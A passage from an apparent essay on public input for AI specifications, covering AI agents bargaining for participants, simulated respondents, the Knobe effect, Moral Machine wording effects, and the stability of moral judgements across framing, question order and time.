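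similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If a character wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Characters got more of what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferred percentages. Agents that spoke later in each round also had more influence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large the least. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no detectable difference.

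Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with five Gemini models, and their results give an estimate of how much these instructions matter. When a character had an agent in the group, the final budget was 75.0 per cent similar to the character's own wishes, compared with 68.8 per cent without one, a difference of 6.2 points. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 added about 3.4. Moving from the most to the least cooperative setting added about 3.1. If these effects add up, the least cooperative agent writing 100-word messages gains about as much over the most cooperative agent writing 5-word messages as an average agent gains over having no agent.

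When some people's agents argue more forcefully than others', the outcome is weaker evidence of what people wanted. Suppose one person finds it insulting when a chatbot recommends professional help, and says so in a few words. Another person wants the recommendation and has an agent that argues for it at length. The draft may favour the recommendation even if both feel equally strongly. An organiser can limit every agent to the same number of words and rotate the speaking order, but it is harder to equalise how firmly agents bargain. Some people also have stronger and more detailed views than others, and may deserve a more forceful agent.

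### What "68 per cent of the gap" means

Anthis and colleagues then had 746 Americans try three versions of the budget task in random order. They had preregistered the comparison, meaning they had recorded their hypotheses in advance.

- In direct discussion, the person wrote their own messages in a chat with four AI agents playing invented people.
- With pluralistic agents, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them.
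- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person, read four mock interviews and wrote the policy alone.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The gap is the lead of direct discussion over the single AI, and the share recovered is how much of that lead the agents achieved:

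share recovered = (agents − single AI) / (direct discussion − single AI)

The table applies this formula to each of their measures, with leads in standard deviations.

| Measure | Agents' lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
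| Satisfaction ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

The 83 presumably differs from the reported 82 because of rounding. The headline figure for satisfaction matches the most favourable of the three measures. It doesn't mean that 68 per cent of people were satisfied, or that an agent represents a person 68 per cent as well as they represent themselves. The difference in fairness between direct discussion and pluralistic agents was small enough to be due to chance.

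The upper end of the gap was also a conversation in which all the other members were AI agents. Nobody in the study had a discussion with other people. When Anthis and colleagues asked them to imagine one, participants split evenly between that and being represented by an agent.

Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt "steamrolled" through their agent. Compared with speaking for themselves, participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more than the average participant did. If people could choose their agents, many might pick stubborn ones, and each would have more reason to do so once others had. Eighty per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation of the process.

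Agents could be useful where people can't participate directly, for example when a developer wants public input on a rule whose justification depends on confidential security information. An agent could see the information and argue from the values of the person it represents, but that person would have to trust a compromise whose reasons they might not see. The study didn't test this case, so its fairness ratings can't show that people would accept such a compromise.

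### Simulated respondents

The characters in the 5,947 discussions were simulated respondents, since a model answered for people who don't exist. Survey organisers are interested in this method because it is fast and cheap. Bots that enter human surveys unnoticed also simulate respondents, but without the organiser's consent. A simulated answer can't support an authority claim, because nobody was asked. It could support a preference claim only if the simulation matches a population whose answers the organiser already partly knows.

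Some evidence suggests that models can predict people's opinions. Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Gudiño and colleagues (2024) in which models predicted individuals' policy choices better than their political orientation did. This result is useful, but political orientation is a fairly weak baseline, since two people with the same politics may easily disagree about what a chatbot should say to a grieving user.

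Average opinions have proved hard to reproduce even with good data, as in the failed simulation of the South Korean deliberative poll. Simulated people can also agree too readily. Anthis and colleagues first had their agents write rules for how groups of AI agents should behave. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest point the software allowed. They rated their own group's rules 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, and other groups' rules 3.97. Anthis and colleagues then switched to budgets because these force people to give something up. A developer that tested a draft specification on such agents could expect them to approve almost anything sensible.

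The spread of opinion around the average is a more serious problem for anyone studying disagreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five AI agents with 407 people from citizens' assemblies on 12 topics. Before any discussion, the average distance between two agents' answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 between two people. Mixing models from different companies raised the agents' average only to about 9.5. Some similarity was inevitable because the agents had identical instructions and no invented backgrounds.

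Giving the agents backgrounds made them disagree too much. In a small pilot on three topics, Flechtner sorted real participants' answers into five clusters per topic and gave each agent the values of one cluster. The average distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure. An organiser can therefore get too little disagreement or too much, depending on the prompt, and needs human data to know which. After discussion, people in the assemblies had moved closer together mainly in the policies they preferred, whereas the agents had moved closer in their reasons and hardly changed their preferences.

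Flechtner also describes a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), who gave 54 models the same questionnaires as 526 assembly participants. They tested whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. For every pair of respondents, the index compares how similar their reasons are with how similar their policy rankings are:

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two similarities)

People scored 0.34 on average and models 0.18. If the individual scores follow this formula, the average gap was 0.33 for people and 0.41 for models, which is a smaller difference than the one between the scores. More than half of the models did about as well as people. These models answered without an invented background, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model can imitate a particular person.

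There is less evidence on minority groups, and it gives little reason for confidence. Anthis and colleagues wrote life stories for their characters because models given only a list of demographic traits tend to produce biased and uniform answers. They also cite an experiment in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. Five clusters per topic, as in Flechtner's pilot, may omit a view that one person in 50 holds.

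Organisers are most tempted to simulate the groups they find hardest to recruit, such as people with little English or no internet access. Organisers also have the fewest human answers from these groups to check the simulation against. If a model attributes the majority's opinion to such a group, the results will show a consensus, and no one from the group will be taking part to dispute it.

Simulation is easier to justify when an organiser uses it to test a procedure. Before any member of the public relied on an agent, the 5,947 discussions revealed that the process rewards long messages, though they can't show what Americans want from AI.

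## Vignette experiments: what an answer means

Even when real people answer for themselves and no AI system rewords their answers, a drafter still has to work out what those answers mean. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this problem for over 20 years using vignettes, many of them about intention, free will and blame. Large majorities in these experiments have often given an answer that several explanations fit equally well.

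### What experimental philosophers do

Philosophers often test a theory against imagined cases. A philosopher may argue against a rival's theory of freedom by writing that "we would not say" a character acted freely. Experimental philosophers ask people outside philosophy what they would say. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) defines the field more broadly, as the use of systematic observation to test factual claims that come up in philosophy. But questionnaires about vignettes are its most common method.

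Research on free will shows how much the description in a vignette can affect people's answers. Nahmias and colleagues tested many philosophers' assumption that most people see free will as incompatible with determinism, the idea that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. They described a universe that keeps starting again from the same conditions, where a woman called Jill steals the same necklace every time. Of 86 participants, 66 per cent said that she did so of her own free will. Nichols and Knobe asked in general terms whether anyone in a deterministic universe could be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no. When they described a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children, only 28 per cent denied that he was fully responsible.

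Nadelhoffer and Nahmias, in *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*, explain that researchers run such studies for different reasons. Some want to know which theories fit common sense. Others study the psychological processes that produce people's judgements. A more critical group argues that philosophers shouldn't use intuitions (immediate judgements about cases) as evidence if those judgements vary with culture or irrelevant details. Researchers can do any of this without believing that the most popular theory is true. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias give that theory only "squatters' rights", meaning that it keeps its place until someone finds a fault in it.

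Public input processes mostly record what people think. The field's best-known experiment shows why someone drafting a specification also needs to know how people reached those views.

### The chairman experiment

Philosophers disagreed about whether someone brings about a side effect intentionally if they foresee it, do not care about it, and act for another reason. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park.

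Each person read one of two vignettes. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming (or helping) the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms (or helps) the environment as predicted. Knobe asked whether the chairman had intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment.

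He then ran a similar experiment with 42 people to check whether the result depended on attitudes to corporations. In the vignette, a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends his soldiers there, knowing that this will move them into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other.

| Vignette | Called the bad side effect intentional | Called the good side effect intentional |
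|---|---|---|
| Chairman and environment | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant and soldiers | 77% | 30% |

The samples were small. The percentages and test statistics are consistent with 32 of 39 people compared with 9 of 39 in the chairman experiment, and 17 of 22 compared with 6 of 20 in the other experiment. But the pattern, now known as the Knobe effect, has held up well. *The Knobe Effect*, a later discussion of the explanations for it, cites replications with other side effects, in other cultures and at other ages.

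The result is surprising because the chairman has the same knowledge, goal and indifference in both versions. If "intentionally" describes only what is in his mind, people should give the same answer to both.

### Rival explanations of the same answers

In *Intentional action in folk psychology* (2003), Knobe reports four experiments and concludes that good and bad are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. On this account, the participants use the word "intentional" correctly, and philosophers were wrong to think that it describes only a state of mind.

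Blame may also distort the answer. People may dislike the chairman who harms the environment, want to hold him responsible, and so overstate how intentional the harm was. Participants gave an average of 4.8 points of blame for the bad side effects, on a scale from 0 to 6, but only 1.4 points of praise for the good ones. Those who gave more praise or blame were also more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggests that this imbalance may explain the effect. However, the ratings can't show whether people call the harm intentional because they blame the chairman, or blame him because they think he acted intentionally.

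Adams and Steadman offer an explanation based on what an answer implies in conversation. If I say that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, I seem to be excusing him. People who want to avoid that impression may answer "yes" even if they think "no" is literally true. Similarly, someone who says they ate lunch voluntarily yesterday suggests that they usually eat it under pressure, although the sentence doesn't mean that. Adams and Steadman accept, as Knobe points out in his reply, that people use "intentionally" as the experiment found, but they doubt that this use reveals the concept.

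Follow-up experiments can separate these explanations by changing one element of the story at a time.

- Make the side effect bad without making anyone blameworthy. Knobe and Mendlow described a company president who approves a plan that will raise sales in one state and lower them by less in another. Participants gave her little blame for the lost sales, yet most of them said that she lowered those sales intentionally. A wish to blame her can't explain this, and neither can a wish to avoid excusing her.
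- Take out the morality altogether. The philosopher Edouard Machery did this in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008) with a customer who wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version it costs a dollar more than before, and in the other it comes with a free commemorative cup. The customer doesn't care either way. Far more people said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally than said that he got the cup intentionally. Machery suggests that people see the dollar, like the harm to the environment, as a cost that someone knowingly accepts in return for a benefit.
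- Let people express blame in another way. Knobe's participants had a separate scale for it, so they didn't need the word "intentionally" to condemn the chairman. This weakens the conversational explanation but does not rule it out, because someone who has just given him five points of blame may feel that "not intentional" would contradict it.

The lost-sales case is strong evidence that blame and conversation don't fully explain the effect. The smoothie case raises a similar doubt about Knobe's own account, since nobody thinks it's morally bad to pay an extra dollar. Blame could still add to the effect in the chairman's case, where people have someone to be angry with.

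The explanation a drafter accepts would affect how they word a rule. Suppose people agree that a model should never intentionally mislead a user. A model then simplifies its account of a drug, foreseeing that the user will form a slightly false belief. If Knobe is right, many people will count this as intentionally misleading if the user takes a wrong dose, but not if the simplification does some unexpected good. If blame distorts their answers, the rule they agree with is narrower than their reactions suggest. The drafter can avoid the problem by asking about foreseen false beliefs directly and leaving "intentionally" out of the rule.

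### Kauppinen's argument against surveys

Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, argues that surveys can't reveal concepts at all. A philosopher who writes "we would say" is not predicting what most visitors to a park will answer. The philosopher is claiming that people would give a certain answer under three conditions:

1. They are competent users of the concept.
2. They consider the case in good conditions, with enough time and attention and without distorting influences such as anger.
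3. Only the meaning of the words affects their answer, and not what the answer might suggest in conversation.

Kauppinen calls answers that meet these conditions "robust intuitions" and all others "surface intuitions". He explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Some people regularly forget to carry a digit when they add large numbers. They still mean addition by the plus sign, and would accept being corrected. A majority could make such a mistake, so counting answers can't show which ones are right.

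Kauppinen sees problems with trying to filter unreliable answers out of a survey. An organiser who uses a control question to test competence must count some answers as wrong, and so must already have a view about the concept. To find out whether people considered a case properly, someone has to ask for their reasons, discuss how the case compares with others and check that they did not add details to the story, which amounts to a philosophical dialogue. Conversational effects are hard to detect because nobody knows whom respondents imagine they are talking to when they tick a box.

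Kauppinen illustrates the alternative with a survey by Shaun Nichols, in which nearly 85 per cent of students said that a psychopath who doesn't care about hurting people can still understand that it is wrong. Kauppinen would ask the students about a friend who claims to be convinced that eating meat is wrong but has no inclination to stop. Anyone who doubts the friend's sincerity then has to explain why the psychopath is different. Kauppinen admits that such questioning always risks leading people towards the answer the questioner wants. The moral graph project shows that this risk is real, because its chatbot started with a participant's statement that abortion is murder and ended with a card about religious adherence.

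He also argues that the students' answers can't have revealed their concepts. If the answers had, the 85 per cent and the 15 per cent would have different concepts and would be talking past each other when they seem to disagree. But they obviously do disagree, so they must share a concept.

This argument leaves out the possibility that an answer is fallible evidence. If each person applies a shared concept correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority in a large sample will almost certainly be right. But when mistakes have a common cause, such as a misleading word or a dislike of chairmen, everyone is pushed in the same direction, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

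### How experimental philosophers reply

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias answer that Kauppinen's alternative has worse problems. Kauppinen allows that philosophers can mostly rely on reflection and years of ordinary conversation, without running studies. But philosophers who consult their own judgements, or those of friends and students, are prone to notice what supports their theory and to overestimate how many people agree with them. They are also a small, self-selected group with similar training. Research would have to establish how closely their judgements match everyone else's.

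They also object that critics treat a varied field as a single project. A researcher who wants to know how anger affects judgements of intention needs the surface intuitions that Kauppinen would discard. Weigel (2009) argues in *Experimental Philosophy Is Here to Stay* that the objections to the studies of free will and intentional action can be answered, and that the movement would have raised important questions about method even if they couldn't.

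The strongest reply is that an experiment need not stop at one question. Sytsma and colleagues describe how researchers repeat a study while "turning the dials", which means changing the materials, the method or the people to see when a result holds. The study of blame in the case of the lost sales did this. A researcher can also give people more time, explain a confusing phrase, or have half of them consider a related case before they answer. Random assignment then shows whether the change affected their answers. This doesn't prove that anyone has reached the robust intuition, but a dialogue that ends because both people are tired doesn't prove it either.

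Kauppinen is right that a single vote is poor evidence of what someone would say after careful thought. This is a serious problem for a drafter who wants to know how people understand "harm" or "respect", but it matters less if the drafter only wants to know whether an AI's answer annoys people.

### Whether the arguments matter more than the intuitions

Kauppinen and many of the people he criticises assume that philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch deny this. In their view, philosophers who present a thought experiment also argue for their verdict, and they rest the verdict on those arguments rather than on intuition. A survey of how many people share the verdict would then have little bearing on whether the philosopher is right.

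A debate that Kauppinen recounts gives this view some support. Philosophers disagreed about whether a person can sincerely judge something good without being moved by it at all. In 1944 Henry David Aiken objected that he could recognise Tchaikovsky's music as good, because so many discerning people admired it, yet have no wish to listen to it. R. M. Hare replied in 1952 that people sometimes use "good" to report what others call good, without endorsing it themselves. Hare gave a reason for setting the example aside rather than counting how many readers shared his reaction.

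But some of an argument's premises rest on judgements about cases. Hare's reply works only if readers agree that a person who reports other people's approval is not making the judgement in question. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias make a similar point about free will. If a philosopher says that the principles behind a conclusion are intuitive, even if the conclusion is not, researchers can ask people about the principles. Cappelen and Deutsch are right to insist on the reasons, but their point does not make data about people's judgements irrelevant.

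The dispute is partly about whether public input should collect reasons or count votes. Suppose most respondents want a chatbot to refuse all questions about abortion because they think it gets the medical facts wrong. If tests show that its facts are accurate, their argument fails no matter how many of them accept it. But they still want the refusal, at least until they learn about the tests. A count can therefore support a claim about what people want even when their reasons are bad. A moral claim needs more than a count, and whether agreement gives it any support is a separate question.

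### How answer options created a preference

The Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, is the best-known attempt to collect moral judgements for use in designing machines. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players saw a car that could not avoid a fatal accident and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The scenarios varied nine factors at once, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people at risk.

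Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor affected the chance that players would spare a character. That chance was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. In a straight choice between a young and an old person, players would therefore spare the young one about 75 per cent of the time (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49). Players also strongly preferred to spare humans over animals and more lives over fewer, and had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. Awad and colleagues did not want governments simply to follow these preferences, but warned of a backlash if cars gave children no priority.

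Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that Moral Machine players who thought sex, age and status should not count had no way to say so. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program cars, one factor at a time. Some had to choose which group the car should save, and others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7 per cent of those without the equal-treatment option saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of those with it chose equal treatment.

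The two results are compatible, because most people may want a car to ignore sex but still favour women when forced to choose. The forced choice then records only how they would break a tie. A developer that programmed cars to save women because of the 87.7 per cent figure would give almost everyone something they didn't want.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the new option, "treat equally", was also biased because it mentioned no deaths, while the other two options described the car killing someone. They suggested an equally accurate wording, in which the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had also tested a less attractive wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage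 points on half of the questions, though 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore sex.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The most common position was the midpoint for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age. The slider data therefore supported their earlier finding of a preference for the young, but not their earlier estimate for status. However, each slider started at a position the software had estimated from the player's own choices, which may have encouraged players to stay close to it. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that players had moved, but players may have moved those less far than they would have from the midpoint.

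"Equally" was also ambiguous. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that certain features must not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for a choice but doesn't determine what the car should do. If a woman is in the car's path and the only escape would kill a man, the car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate from one accident to the next. All three policies ignore sex, but they can result in different people being killed.

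Paulo and colleagues therefore offered 102 people a specific rule as the third option. Staying on course was chosen over saving a particular person by 76 per cent, random choice by 67 per cent and alternation by 61 per cent. The effect of the wording is clearest for age.

| Option offered beside saving the young or the old | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both equally | 77.3% |
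| Decide without considering personal features | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (average of the three) | 41.2% |

The samples differed, so the wording may not account for the whole decline. But someone would report a large majority for ignoring age if they saw only the top row, and a majority for saving the young if they saw only the bottom row.

### What agreement with "be neutral on abortion" could mean

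A developer could run into all of these problems with a short, popular rule. Suppose 80 per cent of respondents agree that a chatbot should "be neutral on abortion". Like "treat equally", the phrase sounds good and mentions no drawbacks. Like impartiality, it rules out taking sides but leaves open what the model should do when a user asks a question. People who agree could mean any of the following.

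| What a respondent may want | Follow-up question that would show it |
|---|---|
| The model stays off the subject | A user asks for the main arguments on each side. Should the model give them? |
| The model explains the arguments but gives no verdict | After hearing the arguments, the user asks which side is right. Should the model answer? |
| The model gives both sides equal space, even on factual questions | A user asks about the medical risks of an abortion. Should the model give equal space to claims that the research doesn't support? |
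| The model helps both sides equally | One student wants a speech defending abortion rights and another wants a speech against them. Should the model write both, or neither? |
| The model does nothing that could influence a decision | A pregnant user has decided on an abortion and asks how to find a clinic. Should the model tell her, and should it mention adoption? |
| The model doesn't support the other side | If the model could share your view of abortion, would you prefer that to neutrality? |

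The question about sharing the respondent's view identifies people for whom neutrality is a second choice. They may think abortion is clearly wrong, or clearly a right, and expect a technology company to disagree with them, so their agreement is partly a judgement about the company. Others may agree because answering "no" would seem like asking for propaganda, much as answering "not intentional" seems like excusing the chairman. The organiser can test for this by replacing the "agree" and "disagree" options with descriptions of what the model would do, including staying silent.

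An experiment modelled on Knobe's could show whether people apply "neutral" evenly. Half of the respondents would read that a model refused to write a speech for abortion rights, and the other half that it refused to write one against them. Everyone would then say whether the refusal was neutral. The organiser would need to report the answers of supporters and opponents of abortion rights separately. Suppose 80 per cent of each group call the refusal neutral when the speech was for the other side, but only 40 per cent do when it was for their own. If the groups are the same size, both versions would average 60 per cent, and people would seem to apply the word evenly.

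Even if respondents sincerely agree with the rule, there may be no behaviour that a majority supports. If half of the 80 per cent who agree want the model to avoid the subject and the other half want it to set out the arguments on both sides, only 40 per cent of respondents support each behaviour. The drafter would have to go back and ask each group whether it would accept the other's choice.

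## Repeated experiments: whether answers stay the same

Going back to respondents only helps if they still hold the view they gave the first time. People may change an answer when the organiser words the question differently, asks it after a different question, or asks it again a week later. A result may also fail to replicate when another team asks other people the same question. Researchers have measured all four kinds of stability, mostly with moral dilemmas, and a result can be stable in one way but not another.

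### Different words for the same choice

In the best-known experiment on wording, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Of the participants who read this description, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Other participants read that 400 people would die under that option, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent chose it.

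Most wording effects are smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments that described moral choices in terms of either gains or losses, with 49,564 participants in total. Where different people saw each wording, the average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this reduced the average to 0.22. If opinion is evenly split, 0.50 corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points between the two wordings, and 0.22 to about nine. A change of wording could therefore easily reverse a majority of 54 per cent, but probably not one of 80 per cent.

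Answers also depend on the word used for the judgement. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, found that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The choice of word explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers, and O'Hara and colleagues concluded that this effect did not undermine research on moral judgement.

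Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, were less willing to treat the words as interchangeable. They asked 660 people about sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause harm to prevent a greater harm. People judged the act more harshly when asked whether the person should do it than when asked whether it was wrong or impermissible. Telling participants that the act was illegal also made their judgements harsher, and this effect was almost twice as large for "impermissible" as for any other term. If a drafter asks whether it is "permissible" for a model to explain lock-picking, the answers may therefore partly reflect what people believe about the law.

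Even the form of the answer can change the result. Across six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals* that which of two acts people judged worse could depend on whether they saw the acts together or separately. Landy (2023) tested 134 students in two sessions about two weeks apart and found almost no difference between choosing and rating. But a matching task, in which people typically supply a number that would make two options equal, gave a very different result (d = 0.81). The agreement between choices and ratings is reassuring for OpenAI's studies, which used both. The effect of seeing options together is less reassuring, because OpenAI's participants compared four answers side by side, while a user normally sees one.

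### Question order and trained judges

Philosophers could answer evidence that people's judgements are unstable with the expertise defence. On this view, the responses of trained judges are what matter, and years of practice with thought experiments should teach a philosopher to ignore irrelevant details. Similarly, a physicist doesn't revise a theory because most people misjudge how a ball will fall.

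This defence is fairly easy to test because researchers can give philosophers the same cases, as Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* points out. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) did so in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. They then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, that was designed to give philosophers every chance to do better. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

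The main cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In Switch, the person diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one man. In Push, the person pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path. In Drop, the person pulls a lever that drops the hiker into its path through a trapdoor. Each participant judged Switch and one of the other two, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

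Switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or Drop (d = 0.62). The average rating for Push changed little, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came later. People who have just condemned a push seem to judge the switch more harshly, while those who have just accepted the switch still condemn the push. The order therefore also affected how many people gave both cases the same rating.

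| Participants | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who judged Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who judged Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The order effect looks larger among the ethicists, but with only 99 of them, the difference from other philosophers could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these problems were no less affected than the others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of all participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order effect did not shrink.

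The wording of the disease problem also affected philosophers just as much. Of those who read how many people would "die", 79 per cent chose the risky programme, compared with 32 per cent of those who read how many would "be saved". The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be rational, because people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have the same effect in a second, similar problem. Instead, answers moved closer to an even split when people had just seen a problem with the opposite wording.

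These results are strong evidence against the expertise defence for these dilemmas, although philosophers may still be better than other people at finding ambiguities or constructing arguments. Their views on principles may also be steadier. In the 2012 study, order affected whether philosophers agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect: 62 per cent agreed in one order and 46 per cent in the other. In the larger study, the shares were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

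A developer therefore can't assume that a panel of ethicists will give stable answers to hard cases. The mental health experts in *Chain of Alignment* had a different task, which was to predict which rules would help people in distress. Clinicians can sometimes learn from what happens to their patients, but nobody can find out whether diverting a boxcar was right by observing what happens afterward.

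Order could easily affect judgements about AI models in the same way. Respondents who have just condemned a model for tailoring political persuasion to a father of two may judge a general campaign speech more harshly than people who saw the speech first. A survey that always put the tailored message first would then make the public look more hostile to political content than one that put the speech first.

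### Whether most answers survive a change of wording or order

Framing can change the average answer while leaving most individual answers the same. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues this against philosophers who take such effects as proof that moral intuitions are unreliable. If 60 per cent of people approve of an act under one description and 40 per cent under another, she infers that the description determined the answers of 20 per cent, and that the other 80 per cent would have answered the same either way. In the experiments she reviewed that found a significant effect, most of which tested question order, an average of 80 per cent of answers were unchanged. She thinks this may well be reliable enough for an intuition to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

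McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their answer. People can move in both directions. For example, 60 of 100 people might approve under one description and 40 disapprove. If 40 of the 60 would disapprove under the other description, and 20 of the 40 would approve, approval would fall from 60 to 40 per cent, but 60 people would have changed their answer. Demaree-Cotton's 80 per cent is therefore the largest share of answers that could have stayed the same, and the real share could be much lower.

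To find out whether framing changes a person's answer, researchers have to show both versions of a question to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of moral intuitions. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) argues that framing effects can still be a problem for philosophers' methods even if moral intuitions are reliable overall.

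Demaree-Cotton also expects weaker framing effects on everyday questions than on trolley problems, because research outside ethics suggests that strong attitudes and personal involvement make people less susceptible to framing. This is plausible, and it suggests that wording will most affect answers about AI situations people haven't experienced. Someone who has been upset by a chatbot's canned referral to a therapist may give the same answer about such referrals however the question is worded, but few people have comparable experience of an AI agent that receives conflicting instructions from a business and its customer.

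### The same person on another day

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people judged the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. The dilemmas came in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed. The correlation between a person's ratings on the two occasions averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. On average, 14 per cent of answers crossed the midpoint of the scale between "should do it" and "should not". More than half of the participants reversed at least one answer.

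To check whether people had good reasons for changing their answers, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked them to judge the dilemmas a third time, and 241 did. Someone persuaded by a new argument should usually stick to the new answer, but people who had reversed an answer between the first two sessions were more likely than others to reverse it again. Only 16 per cent said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas, and those people accounted for fewer than a fifth of the reversals. Most of the changes therefore seem to have had little to do with reasons.

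Questions about kidney allocation are closer to what AI developers ask people, because participants choose between two options that differ in several ways. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs, including six that were repeated in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. In the second experiment, these six appeared twice per session, so a participant could see each one up to 20 times. In one repeated pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependant and is underweight, while patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants and is obese. A has waited longer, and B could work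 more hours after the operation.

The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person chose whichever patient they picked more often. In the second experiment, which had 52 usable participants, stability was about 99 per cent or higher for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 per cent for the three controversial pairs. The measure slightly overstates stability, since someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59 per cent on average. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

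Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Boerstler and colleagues discarded sessions in which a person failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds in the example above, compared with 9.1 for their other answers. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, because answers to one uncontroversial pair were 99 per cent stable even though the patients differed in all five features.

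The best predictor of switching was how close the choice was for the participant. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and used the weights to score the patients. The smaller the gap between two patients' scores, the more often that participant switched (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43). Some of this correlation may be an artefact of the method, since the weights came from the same participant's choices. The sample was also small and unusually diligent, as 30 of the 82 people recruited were excluded for answering too few questions. Less committed respondents might change their answers more often.

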